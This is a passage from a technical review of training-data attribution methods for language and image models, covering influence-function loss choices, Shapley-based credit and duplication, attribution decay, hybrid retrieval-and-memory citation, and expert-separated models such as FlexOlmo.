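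The researchers traced the failures to how the methods score tokens. The usual loss multiplies each token's gradient by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. Suppose the model has learned the bridge article so well that it gives "1932" a probability of 99%. That token's gradient shrinks to a hundredth of its size, while a random adjective with a probability of 20% keeps four-fifths of its gradient. When the gradients are summed over the whole document, the other tokens outweigh the one that matters.

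To fix this, Yu and colleagues replaced the usual loss, −log *p*, with the negative log-odds:

$$L_{\text{nlo}} = -\log \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \nabla L_{\text{CE}} = (1-p)\, \nabla L_{\text{nlo}}$$

Here *L*<sub>CE</sub> is the usual loss. The second change was to count only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test, a simple product of gradients found 1% of the right documents. Changing the loss raised this to 35%, using only the top tokens raised it to 30%, and doing both raised it to 100%. Across six methods, the two changes together added 35 to 72 percentage points.

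The derivation requires the gradient of the loss that training minimized. The new loss is different, so it needs to be tested by retraining. Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents from Akyürek and colleagues' benchmark and retrained the model. When they removed the most documents, accuracy on the facts dropped by 40% for TRAK with the new loss, compared with 8% before. For EK-FAC with both changes, the drop grew from 30% to 46%. This is better evidence than a tail-patch score because it measures what the model fails to learn without the documents. Some older results, including TrackStar's weak performance at finding stated facts, may therefore partly reflect a poor choice of loss.

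### Training on the output instead

Swapping the gradients of the output and the document in the influence formula leaves the result unchanged, so a document's effect on an output should match the output's effect on the document. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) use this symmetry in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* to score training documents without calculating a gradient for each one.

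Their method, DABGO, makes two altered copies of the model. One takes ten training steps that make the output more likely, and the other takes ten steps that make it less likely. Both kinds of step are scaled to protect weights that matter for the rest of the training data. The score of a training document *x* is the difference between its losses under the two copies:

$$I(x) = \left| L(x, \theta_-) - L(x, \theta_+) \right|$$

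If the output is "the bridge opened in 1932", the encyclopedia article should become easier for the first copy to predict and harder for the second. A recipe should stay about as easy to predict for both.

Berdoz and colleagues trained one small GPT-2-type model on Wikipedia abstracts and another on Project Gutenberg books. They used a version of the tail-patch test that counts any change in the output's probability, up or down. For the ten top-ranked Wikipedia passages, the average change was 78% with DABGO, 57% with BM25 and 9% with TrackStar, which was no better than random selection. BM25 did best when only the top passage counted. For the top three passages, the change with DABGO was 101% when it adjusted the model both to make the output more likely and to make it less likely, compared with 83% when it only made the output less likely and 23% when it only made it more likely.

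TrackStar did poorly here but well on C4. Berdoz and colleagues left out its adjustment for the type of question, but Chang and colleagues' tests suggest that this adjustment makes only a modest difference. More likely reasons are that the models were much smaller and the outputs were whole generated sentences instead of short answers. A test that rewards any change also favors a score based on absolute differences.

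The researchers also checked DABGO by retraining. For four passages generated by the Gutenberg model, they removed the 20, 50 or 100 top-ranked training samples, at most 0.6% of the data, and retrained the model from scratch. The loss on the generated passages rose more than when they removed the samples chosen by BM25, Gecko or TrackStar. Retraining is the right kind of experiment, but four passages are too few to establish that DABGO is better in general. DABGO also has to run through the entire training set twice for each output, which makes it impractical for a large corpus.

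### When methods disagree

Two methods that both measured influence accurately would rank training documents similarly. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* tested for such agreement by fine-tuning seven models on five tasks and using 12 methods to score 1,000 random training documents for each combination of model and task. One test used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, a prediction that guessing would get right half the time.

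Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods belonged to the same family, such as two that use gradients. Between families, only pairs that combined word matching with text embeddings exceeded 65%. Gradient-based and embedding-based rankings were almost uncorrelated. These patterns were similar for all seven models, so they probably reflect the methods rather than the models.

The disagreement may be less serious than it looks, because few of 1,000 random documents are likely to matter much for any particular output, and methods can rank irrelevant documents differently while still identifying the same source. Still, a quick word search evidently can't replace a gradient calculation. The paper also warns that someone could choose whichever method supports their claim. That would be a serious problem for a system that pays authors according to influence, because the choice of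 method would largely determine who gets the money.

### Judging attribution by its use in pretraining

Agreement between attribution methods can't show which of them is right, and retraining large models to check is too expensive. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging attribution by whether it helps developers choose better training data than cheaper methods do on the same total budget, including the cost of the attribution itself.

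They recommend that developers look for a property that influential documents share, turn it into a rule for selecting data, and test the rule on new text. Unlike a ranking of documents, which applies to one training run, a good rule could be reused. They don't recommend just training on more of whatever was influential before, because a model may have nothing left to learn from a document that once taught it a skill, and a document that was useless early on may become valuable once the model has the background to learn from it.

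Their main example is a 2025 study by Coalson and colleagues, who used EK-FAC to find the sources of toxic language in a small model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers then looked at individual tokens and penalized clusters of toxic ones during training, which cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its previous level with little harm to fluency. As in the experiments by Yu and colleagues, the signal was in a few tokens and was not visible in scores for whole documents. Matlin and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether the rule works on a different corpus, or whether a cheap toxicity filter would do as well for the same money.

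The proposal has the merit of being falsifiable, and Matlin and colleagues state that their position fails if rules derived from attribution don't beat the methods that need less computation. But it sets a standard for developers. An author who wants credit needs to know what affected the existing model, and a rule that improves the next model could be based on a mistaken account of the last one. Matlin and colleagues acknowledge that when a change to the data works, the explanation that prompted it may still be wrong.

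## Is some training document always responsible?

Much of what a model writes may have no particular source in its training data, although every method of tracing outputs to that data assumes there is one. If a thousand pages give 1932 as the year a bridge opened, a model trained on all but one of them would still give the right year.

### One fact on several pages

Suppose *n* pages in the training data give the year, any one of them is enough for a model to learn it, and no other page helps. Let *v*(*S*) be 1 if a model trained on the set *S* of these pages answers "1932", and 0 if it doesn't. Then *v*(*S*) is 0 if *S* is empty and 1 otherwise.

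A page's influence, measured by removal, is *v* for all the pages minus *v* for all the pages except that one. If there is only one page, its influence is 1 − 0 = 1. If there are two or more, each page's influence is 1 − 1 = 0, so the scores add up to zero even though the model learned the year only from these pages.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group earns among its members, gives a different answer. Imagine adding the pages to the training set one at a time, in random order, and crediting each page with the change in *v* when it arrives. A page's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Only the first page to arrive changes anything, and each page comes first in 1/*n* of the orders. The formula, in which *N* is the set of all *n* pages, gives the same result:

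$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr] = \frac{0!\,(n-1)!}{n!} = \frac{1}{n}$$

The bracket is zero unless *S* is empty, so only one term remains. A third measure, the Banzhaf value, was originally a measure of voting power. It takes a plain average over all 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> sets of other pages. Again only the empty set contributes, so each page gets 1/2<sup>*n*−1</sup>.

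| Pages giving the year | Removal, per page | Shapley, per page | Banzhaf, per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0 | 1/10 | 1/512 |

Scoring pages by removal can also assign too much credit. If the model needs ten pages to learn the year and the training data contains exactly ten, it can't answer once any one of them is removed. Each page then scores 1, for a total of 10. With an eleventh page, every score drops to zero, while each page's Shapley value falls only from 1/10 to 1/11.

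So whether any page was responsible depends on the measure. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, list four properties that only the Shapley value combines. Members that contribute equally get equal shares, a member that never changes anything gets nothing, scores for separate tasks can be added together, and the shares add up to the whole. Removal and the Banzhaf value have all but the last. That property matters for dividing royalties but is less obviously relevant to finding the cause of an error. A developer who wants the model to stop saying "1932" has to delete all ten pages, and neither ten zeros nor ten equal shares would make that clear.

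*What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) applied the Shapley value to training data. It found mislabeled examples sooner than removal scores did, and for two of the three models, removal scores did about as well as inspecting examples at random. But calculating the Shapley value exactly involves every subset of the data, and even the paper's shortcut, which samples random orderings of the examples, trains a new model at nearly every step, so the method can't be used on a large language model.

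### Copies and near-copies

Under the Shapley value, a source can gain credit by copying its own pages. If an encyclopedia and a tourist site each have one page giving the year, each gets half the credit. If the tourist site then posts its page at nine addresses, it owns nine of the ten pages and gets 90%. Han and colleagues proved that such copying raises the copier's total credit when additional data brings diminishing returns, but not under removal or the Banzhaf value. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) proves that duplicating a whole dataset, even by accident, halves the total credit of the originals, no matter who made the copies.

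Copies of a document in real training data often differ slightly, and a model may learn something from each. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured this by fine-tuning GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, 1,000 times, each time on a random half of 1,500 question-answer pairs. Of these pairs, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 came in groups of five that shared a question, with answers that differed from the original by one word or part of a word.

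| | Unique records | Records with near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of including a record on the loss for that record | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Overlap between the model's answer and the original (BLEU, maximum 1) | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

The models reproduced answers with near-copies about five times as well as answers without them, yet each record with near-copies had only about a third as much influence. Someone who looked only at the influence of individual records would conclude that the models had memorized those with near-copies less.

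Since each model trained on a random half of the records, these averages are in effect Banzhaf values. If each of the five versions had been a full substitute for the others, the influence of each should have fallen to about a sixteenth. It fell much less, so each version still added something. The calculation with *n* pages is therefore an extreme case, at least for a small model with little data.

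### An image generator with parts that switch off

Zheng Dai and David Gifford published the largest test of this problem in *Nature Communications* in August 2026, as described in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026). They found that the more images a generator trains on, the less any one image affects a given output, and they named this "attribution decay".

Dai and Gifford's generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little at a time until a picture remains. Retraining such a model with each image left out in turn would take far too long, so they built an ensemble, a group of smaller diffusion models that average their predictions, and trained each one on a different part of the data.

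In an earlier paper, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), Dai and Gifford explain how they divided the data among the ensemble's members. Each image gets its own code of zeros and ones, with one digit for each member, and only the members whose digit is 1 train on that image. With four members, image A might have the code 1100 and image B the code 1010. Switching off the first two members then leaves none that trained on A, but the third member did train on B. Every code contains the same number of ones, so removing one image can never remove another completely. Four members allow six such codes, and 22 members allow 705,432.

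Removing A also removes one of B's two members. That could change a picture for reasons unrelated to A, but it can't explain why a picture stays the same. A more serious concern is that a generator designed to work with half its parts missing may be unusually insensitive to missing data. To check, Dai and Gifford also trained 1,282 separate models at small scale, and according to MIT, influence declined there too. It also declined when they kept the removed fraction of the data constant.

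The researchers compared the ensembles with 24 ordinary diffusion models trained on the same images. By standard measures, both generated pictures of about equal quality, although the ensembles did poorly with little training data and improved faster as the amount grew.

For each picture, Dai and Gifford removed one item at a time, generated the picture again and recorded the largest change. They did this with 24 ensembles trained on 256 to more than 160,000 images. The largest change shrank as the training set grew, following an inverse power law. With enough data, they could often remove any single image, all the work of any one artist or every photograph of any one person without changing the picture.

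"Without changing" usually means without a visible change. In the 2024 paper, which used a different set of ensembles, only 14 of 3,731 pictures stayed exactly the same after every removal, and all 14 were black-and-white digits. For other pictures, the answer depends on how small a change counts as none. In the same paper, deleting a training image very similar to the output could leave the output looking the same, so resemblance doesn't prove influence in images either.

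### What the MIT result proves

Dai argues that if removing each item in turn changes nothing, it makes little sense to attribute the picture to any of them. But the experiment shows only that no single item was necessary, and an unnecessary item can still have contributed. In the bridge calculation, the model learned the year from two pages, and removing either one changes nothing. In the 2024 paper, Dai and Gifford acknowledge that they never removed several sources together.

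Yavuz (2026), in *'Attribution decay' complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, asked what would happen if a training set contained none of David Hockney's paintings. Dai replied that a generator might still produce something like *A Bigger Splash* if traces of it remained in the data. Parodies and other derivative images could contain such traces.

Dai also noted that if training on people's work is infringement, then "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is." Removal therefore seems a poor legal test, since a company could escape responsibility by copying more. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told MIT that attribution will probably fail for interesting models, so courts will need other ways to assess copying.

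### Does influence also shrink in text?

MIT calls it an open question whether attribution decay occurs in large language models. The nearest evidence comes from much simpler systems. Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, trained classifiers on film reviews, among other data, and measured how much adding one example improved performance. For an example *z* and a training set of *k* examples, the average improvement was close to

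$$\psi_k(z) \approx \frac{c(z)}{k^{\alpha(z)}}$$

where *c*(*z*) and *α*(*z*) are constants for that example. The exponent *α* was often between 1 and 1.5, so ten times as much data would cut an example's contribution to between a tenth and a thirtieth. The rate varied between examples, and some kept their value much longer than others. However, the formula describes average performance, which can hide a large effect on one answer. A page about an obscure bridge may contribute almost nothing to a model's overall accuracy and still be the only source of the bridge's opening year.

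### Facts and procedures

The number of documents behind an answer may also depend on the kind of question. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to rank 5 million pretraining documents for two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

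For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The influential documents for those questions often showed a method instead, such as a formula or code for calculating a slope. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to others with different numbers. Each document usually had less influence on a mathematical answer than on a factual one.

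This suggests that factual answers depend on a few specific documents and reasoning on many general ones, but one result is evidence against this. In the larger model, the top documents accounted for a slightly greater share of the total influence on mathematical questions than on factual ones. Ruis and colleagues say this could be noise, or that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorize it. They also searched only a sample of the pretraining data, which may have lacked the most important documents.

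The method could also have missed some answers because of the flaw that Yu and colleagues found in the usual loss. A line such as "7 − 4 = 3" is very predictable, so a document containing it could score low even if the model had learned subtraction from such documents.

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* used retraining to test how many indirectly relevant texts together affect small Wikipedia-trained models' grasp of 15 points of English grammar. For each point, the researchers found the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the construction being tested, about 2.5% of the corpus, and trained new models without them. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they removed similar sentences at random. Removing the sentences selected for a different point of grammar lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points.

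The selected sentences were therefore responsible, as a group, for something specific. But the models had only about 67 million parameters, and the test had them choose the grammatical sentence from a pair rather than write an answer. Even if the result holds for chatbots, a list of 60,000 sentences is not much use as a citation.

### When there is one source

The objection doesn't apply to everything a model writes. If only one page gives a fact, removal, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value all assign it full responsibility. In the experiment by Meeus and colleagues, the most influential record for a unique answer was nearly always easy to pick out, and on average it had about nine times the influence of the runner-up. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that removing near-duplicates from the corpus mostly didn't affect the texts whose prediction depended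 most on their own presence in the training data. One would expect this if few of those texts had near-duplicates.

Memorized passages are also traceable, although the source may be a work rather than a single document. If a training set contains 50 copies of a novel that a model can recite, all 50 have the same author. The main difficulty in attributing rare facts and recited passages is therefore finding the source. But even a perfect search would find no single document that the model needed for widely repeated facts or general skills.

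### Credit for groups

When no single page is responsible, a group of pages can be. Removing all ten pages that give the bridge's opening year removes the answer, so together they have an influence of 1. But the group has to include every document that could substitute for those removed. Dai and Gifford removed artists' entire output and often saw no change, presumably because other artists' work could take its place.

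Payment is more practical when documents are grouped. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) proposes dividing royalties among copyright owners by Shapley value. Scoring owners takes far fewer calculations than scoring every document. Ghorbani and Zou had already valued medical data this way, treating 22 British health centers as the contributors to a model that predicts cancer. One center had a clearly negative value for colon cancer, meaning that its data made the predictions worse.

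When credit is divided among owners, an owner can get a larger share by splitting into several companies. Suppose publisher A has one page giving the year in a model's answer and publisher B has three. If each publisher counts as one contributor, each gets half the credit. If B divides its pages among three subsidiaries, there are four contributors, and B's subsidiaries get three-quarters. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call this a shell company attack. They prevent it by calculating a value for each document and adding up the values for each owner, so dividing documents among companies doesn't change their combined share.

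In this example, however, their rule gives B three-quarters from the start, because B has three of the four pages. Splitting no longer increases the payment, but copying does. Any rule that scores pages, treats identical ones equally and pays out the full amount has the same result. Avoiding it would require identifying the original page, and web pages rarely record that information.

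## Do the two kinds of attribution work better together?

Retrieval can supply a page that supports an answer, but only if the search finds one. Tracing an answer to training data doesn't depend on that search, but current methods often pick the wrong document. A hybrid system uses both methods so that each can make up for some of the other's failures.

### The argument for hybrids

Schreieder and colleagues recommend research on combining the two kinds of attribution because non-parametric attribution can be no better than its retrieval system and leaves much of the information stored in the model's weights unused. In a later version of their survey, they add that even coarse signals from the weights could make up for some retrieval failures.

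The dataset tags that Mo and colleagues use in DebugLM are one such signal. Suppose a search for a bridge's opening year returns only pages about other bridges. The model might still answer "1932" and add the tag of an encyclopedia dataset. A reader couldn't confirm the year from the tag, but the system could use it to decide where to search again.

A rough calculation suggests that citing from memory might add more wrong citations than correct ones. In the earlier example of a retrieval ceiling, the search found documents for 70 of 100 claims, and the model cited 63 of them correctly. If the model also named a source from memory for each of the other 30 claims, and was right 24% of the time, about the precision that active indexing achieved on fictitious articles, the answer would gain 7 correct citations, for a total of 70, and 23 wrong ones.

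### A test with better and worse retrieval

Huang and colleagues compared hybrids with memory alone and with retrieval alone. They varied retrieval quality by mixing the results of two retrievers, BM25 and a dense retriever. The dense retriever, which compares vectors, worked better on their documents. The mix ranged from all five documents in the prompt coming from BM25 to all five coming from the dense retriever.

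The memory-only system was a model trained with active indexing. The retrieval-only system read the five documents and three worked examples. The joint system started from the memory-only model and was trained further on questions with retrieved documents, some from each retriever. It first assessed whether the documents were sufficient, then answered and cited sources from the prompt, memory or both.

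A fallback pipeline tried retrieval first, and if the model declined to answer because the documents were inadequate, the joint model took over. An "oracle" took the better of the memory-only and retrieval-only outputs for each question. Nobody could build the oracle, because that would require knowing which output is better, but it shows what perfect choices between the two would achieve.

Memory-only performance doesn't change with retrieval quality. Retrieval alone did worse than memory at the BM25 end of the scale and better at the dense end, and the hybrids were generally the best real systems throughout. These are the percentages of correct answers on the fictitious articles at two points on the scale:

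| System | 20% dense, 80% BM25 | 100% dense |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Retrieval only | 19.8 | 62.2 |
| Joint model | 36.1 | 59.2 |
| Fallback pipeline | 32.9 | 62.5 |
| Oracle | 41.8 | 70.5 |

With poor retrieval, both hybrids did far better than retrieval alone, but the joint model beat memory alone by only 4.2 points and the fallback pipeline by one. With good retrieval, the fallback pipeline beat retrieval alone by 0.3 points, or three questions out of 1,000, and the joint model was three points behind.

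The comparison also lacks a control for training. The joint model was trained to handle poor documents, whereas the retrieval-only system was given only the three examples. Testing a model with the same training but without active indexing would show how much of the gain comes from memory.

Mixing two retrievers also simulates failures that are easier to recover from than some on the web. The actively indexed model had trained on every document in the collection, so it may have learned what the search missed. On the web, a search can fail because a page is new or blocks crawlers, and the model may not have been trained on that page either.

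### When memory and retrieval disagree

Huang and colleagues also divided the questions according to which of the two basic systems answered correctly. The table gives the size of each group and the hybrids' accuracy within it, in percent:

| Retrieval | | Only memory right | Only retrieval right | Both right or both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% dense | Share of questions | 22.0 | 9.9 | 68.1 |
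| | Joint model | 58.2 | 66.7 | 24.5 |
| | Fallback pipeline | 41.8 | 88.9 | 21.9 |
| 100% dense | Share of questions | 8.3 | 38.6 | 53.1 |
| | Joint model | 51.8 | 75.6 | 48.4 |
| | Fallback pipeline | 6.0 | 99.5 | 44.4 |

With good retrieval, the fallback pipeline nearly always kept the document-based answer, whether or not it was correct. Of the 83 questions that the model answered correctly from memory alone but incorrectly with retrieval, the pipeline answered only five correctly. A fallback helps only if the model detects that its documents are inadequate, which it rarely did here.

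Huang and colleagues conclude that the hybrids adapt sensibly, relying more on memory when retrieval is poor. With poor retrieval, however, the joint model's correct answers in the first two groups add up to only 19.4% of all questions, while a system that always relied on memory would have scored 22.0% on the same groups.

The joint model's advantage over memory therefore came entirely from the last group, where it got 24.5% right and each basic system got 14.5%. It must have answered some questions that neither basic system could. Huang and colleagues suggest that it combined partial evidence from both sources, though its extra training could also have made it better at reading the documents.

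The best hybrid scored 5.7 points below the oracle with poor retrieval and 8.0 points below it with good retrieval. The 5.7-point gap understates the harm from bad choices, because the joint model lost 12.5 points on questions that exactly one basic system got right but gained back 6.8 on the others.

Huang and colleagues also propose the reverse order, in which a model cites from memory when its confidence is high and retrieves documents only when it is low. This would avoid many searches, but the model's confidence would have to reflect how reliable its memory is. They haven't tested the approach.

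### Choosing a method for each claim

A single answer can draw on both the prompt and the model's weights. Suppose the model writes, "The bridge opened in 1932 and has blue lights at night." The system could split this into two claims, decide which source each came from, and apply the matching attribution method.

Only the tourist page in the prompt mentions the blue lights. If the system classifies the claim about the lights as coming from the prompt, a removal method such as ContextCite should identify the page. If it classifies the year as coming from memory, it would search the training text or calculate the influence of training documents, and ideally find the encyclopedia article. The reader would then see a different source for each claim.

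A classification mistake carries over to the citation. If the system wrongly decides that the year came from the prompt, it will probably cite the tourist page. The page does give the year, so nobody checking the citation would notice the error. If the system wrongly decides that the lights came from memory, it will search the training data and may return an article about another bridge's lights.

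Even an accurate classifier would make many such mistakes, because claims from memory are relatively rare. Suppose 80 of 1,000 claims came from memory, close to the rate that Abbas and colleagues measured for one model, and the classifier is right 92% of the time, about as often as the AttriWiki probe was on its own test examples. It would send about 74 claims from memory to the training-data search, along with about 74 that came from the prompt.

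The search then adds its own errors. In DataDignity, Li and colleagues' best method placed a correct source among its top ten documents 52.2% of the time. At that rate, the system would list a correct training document for about 38 of the 148 claims it searched for. This figure is only illustrative because it combines results from different models and datasets, but nobody appears to have tested the complete design.

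### Can a system tell which source a claim came from?

Abbas and colleagues compared ten ways of making this decision, using claims they labeled by putting false dates into the passages. Each score below, averaged over six models, is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen claim from memory as more likely to be from memory than a randomly chosen claim from the passages, so guessing gives 0.5.

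| What the method measures | Score |
|---|---|
| How much the passages change the model's prediction of the date itself | 0.79 |
| The same change, averaged over the whole sentence | 0.67–0.70 |
| The effect of removing or isolating passages | 0.59–0.67 |
| Whether a passage supports the claim | 0.51 |

The best methods run the model with and without the passages and compare its predictions at the position of the date. As with ContextCite, the difference is small if the model can predict the date without the passages.

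This measures what the model had learned rather than what it used. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the date without passages for 220 of the claims, but it gave the false date from the passage for 191 of them. The score for this kind of method fell to 0.65 when Abbas and colleagues looked only at claims the model had already learned, which are the ones a hybrid system most needs to attribute.

They say support checks fail because a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer. This explains ordinary searches well, since the page and the model's memory usually agree, but it doesn't fit their own test. They had replaced the date in every passage, so all 35 of Qwen2.5-7B's claims from memory contradicted the passages they cited. The entailment model still rated these claims as better supported, on average, than the claims that came from the passages. It seems to have been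 poor at detecting mismatched dates, which a simple comparison of the numbers would have caught.

The labels are uncertain too. When the false date was two to five years off, 4.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's claims came from memory, but when it was 120 to 200 years off, 16.3% did. The test therefore partly measures how readily a model rejects an implausible date. In about a quarter of the tests, Qwen2.5-14B gave both the false date and the one from its memory, with a note that the passage looked wrong. A classifier with only two categories has no good label for such an answer.

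Signals other than the model's output probabilities might do better. Abbas and colleagues argue that once the passage is in the prompt, a detector is "reading the wrong quantity", but they tested only output probabilities. The AttriWiki probe uses the model's internal states with the passage present, and it still did fairly well when passages contradicted the model's memory. Running the probe on the claims Abbas and colleagues used would help test whether internal states work better.

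A model's internal states may also differ without showing where a particular answer came from. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu and colleagues compare how a model processes documents that were in its training data with how it processes documents that weren't. They caution that their method detects only average differences between the two groups.

Asking the model for its source is simpler, but its report is hard to trust because Afendulev and colleagues could reverse such a report after the model had already written the answer.

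### When is a warning worth showing?

A system could skip the training-data search and just warn readers that a claim probably came from memory. Suppose a missed claim costs *c* times as much as a false warning, and let *p* be the share of warnings that are correct. The average benefit of a warning is

$$p\,c - (1 - p) = p\,(1 + c) - 1$$

which is positive only if *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *c*). If both mistakes are equally costly, more than half of the warnings have to be correct. The best detector of Abbas and colleagues reached 45%, so its warnings would do more harm than good.

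Treating false warnings and missed claims as equally bad may be too strict, because a false warning only makes someone check a sound citation, whereas a missed claim leaves them with the wrong source. If a missed claim is five times as bad, warnings break even when one in six is correct. With that weighting, the largest reduction in total weighted error was 46%, for Qwen2.5-14B, but it required warnings on 35% of the claims, and readers might start to ignore them.

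The classification could also help a system decide when to search again. Brink and colleagues found that errors rose by up to 70% when a model relied on an irrelevant passage although its memory held the answer, and by about 30% when it relied on memory although it needed the passage. An unnecessary second search does little harm, so this use could tolerate more false alarms.

### Keeping data outside the weights

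Attribution would be easier if the data never entered the weights. kNN-LM, a design from 2019, keeps a datastore with an entry for every token in a collection of text. Each entry contains a token and the model's internal state just before it. When the model is about to write a token, it finds the entries with the most similar internal states and mixes the tokens they suggest with its own prediction:

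$$p(y \mid x) = \lambda\, p_{\text{datastore}}(y \mid x) + (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{weights}}(y \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the text so far, *y* is a possible next token and *λ* is the share of the prediction that comes from the datastore. Suppose *λ* is 0.25, and "1932" has a probability of 80% under the datastore and 40% under the weights. The combined probability is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%. If the datastore's 80% comes entirely from the encyclopedia article, the article contributed 20 of those 50 percentage points, or two-fifths.

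Deleting the article's entries removes that contribution without retraining. The other three-fifths came from the weights and is as hard to trace as before. The method is also slow, because it searches the datastore for every token, while RAG can search once per answer.

Later designs use the datastore for different purposes. SILO, from 2023, trains the weights on public-domain and permissively licensed text and keeps riskier material, such as copyrighted books, in the datastore, where it can be deleted. NEST, from 2024, can copy whole phrases from retrieved text into the answer. This identifies the source of each copied phrase and saves time, since the model doesn't have to generate every token separately.

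### Giving each dataset its own weights

A dataset can also stay separable after training if it has weights of its own. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) starts with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on public data. Each data owner copies part of every layer and trains the copy, called an expert, on private data while the rest of the model stays frozen. The owner then shares the expert's weights but not the data.

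The combined model contains the public expert and all the private ones. At each layer, a router scores the experts for the current token and uses the highest-scoring few. If *r*<sub>*i*</sub>(**x**) is the score of expert *i* for the internal state **x**, and *M*<sub>*i*</sub>(**x**) is the expert's output, the layer calculates

$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} \text{softmax}(r(\mathbf{x}))_i\, M_i(\mathbf{x})$$

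where the softmax turns the scores into weights. Removing an expert from this sum removes everything the model learned from its owner's data. When Shi and colleagues removed an expert trained on news, the model became worse at writing news, with little effect on other tasks.

This greatly reduces the computation needed to test for influence. To find out whether an encyclopedia publisher's data affected the answer "1932", someone could switch off the publisher's expert and ask again, instead of retraining the model. However, the test identifies a dataset rather than an article, and the answer may not change if the public data also gives the year. The router's scores can't replace this test, because they show only that an expert took part in the calculation.

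The removal may not be quite complete if developers use an optional step to improve the router. In this step, they adjust all the experts' scores together, using public text chosen because it resembles the private data. The remaining experts' scores could then still carry a faint trace of a removed dataset, unless the developers repeat the step without that dataset.

### What separate experts cost

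Shi and colleagues compared FlexOlmo with models of the same general design that trained on all the data together. The test covered public data and three other datasets (mathematics, code and educational text), and the scores are averages over 24 tasks:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public data only | 36.9 |
| Trained together, same computation as FlexOlmo, half the data | 46.3 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
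| Trained together, twice the computation, all the data | 51.5 |

Keeping the datasets separate did not reduce performance at equal computation. Performance was 3.7 points worse than when training on all the data together, which took twice as much computation. It is unknown whether the difference would be similar for today's much larger models.

Running the model also takes more computation, because several experts process each token. A version with three experts needed 2.5 times as much computation per token as OLMo-2 7B, an ordinary model trained with the same amount of computation. The three-expert version averaged 52.8, compared with 49.8 for OLMo-2 7B. Shi and colleagues don't report response times, so the effect on speed is less clear.

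Sharing an expert can also reveal some of the private data. Given the first 32 tokens of documents from the mathematics dataset, FlexOlmo closely reproduced the continuation for 0.7% of them. The mathematics expert alone did so for 1.6%, compared with 0.1% for a public model that hadn't trained on the data. For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend training methods that formally limit such leaks.

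### When two weak signals agree

If retrieval and citation from memory identify the same document, a hybrid system might treat the agreement as confirmation. The agreement is weaker evidence the more often the two methods make the same mistake.

Suppose citations from memory are right 24% of the time and citations of retrieved documents are right 60% of the time, independently of each other. Then both are right for 14.4% of claims and both are wrong for 30.4%. If two wrong citations match only once in 1,000 cases, a document cited by both methods is almost certainly correct, but if wrong citations match 30% of the time, that document is correct only 61% of the time.

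Both methods could plausibly make the same mistake, because a matching name or title can mislead either one. When Huang and colleagues asked their model when Copenhagen's basketball season ended in 2023, it cited the Wikipedia article "Copenhagen", which doesn't contain the answer. A search could easily return the same article. Nobody seems to have measured how often the two methods share a mistake, so designers of a hybrid system can't yet tell how much confidence to place in a source when both methods agree on it.

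Agreement on a fact can mislead too. If an early web page gave the wrong opening year and others copied it, the model may have learned the mistake from one copy while the search finds another. The copies would look like independent evidence, although both come from the same page.

### Will readers understand two kinds of citation?

Worledge and colleagues note that some attributions identify a document that both supports an output and influenced it. A reader could treat such a document as an ordinary source. But when one document supports the output and a different one influenced it, an interface needs labels to show why both appear. For the bridge, the label beside the tourist page might read "Check the year here", and the one beside the encyclopedia article "The model may have learned this here".

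Readers could still take the second link as further proof, or they could think it is broken because the most influential passages often don't state the fact. Huang and colleagues leave for future work how citations from memory affect readers' trust, and Brink and colleagues also call for tests with users. Without such tests, it seems safer to show readers the supporting page and give the estimated training source only to people investigating the model.

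### What outsiders can use when the training data is secret

The survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) notes that developers often conceal their training data. When they do, outsiders can use only the part of a hybrid system that cites retrieved documents. They may not even be able to tell whether a claim came from training data or a retrieved document, since Abbas and colleagues' best detector needs token probabilities that leading commercial models don't expose.

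A developer could run the missing kind of attribution privately, but readers would have to trust the results. FlexOlmo offers a partial alternative, because data owners can contribute a separate expert trained on their documents while keeping the documents secret. Anyone with the combined model can switch that expert off and measure what changes. This shows how much the dataset matters to an answer, but not which document was responsible or whether it was right.
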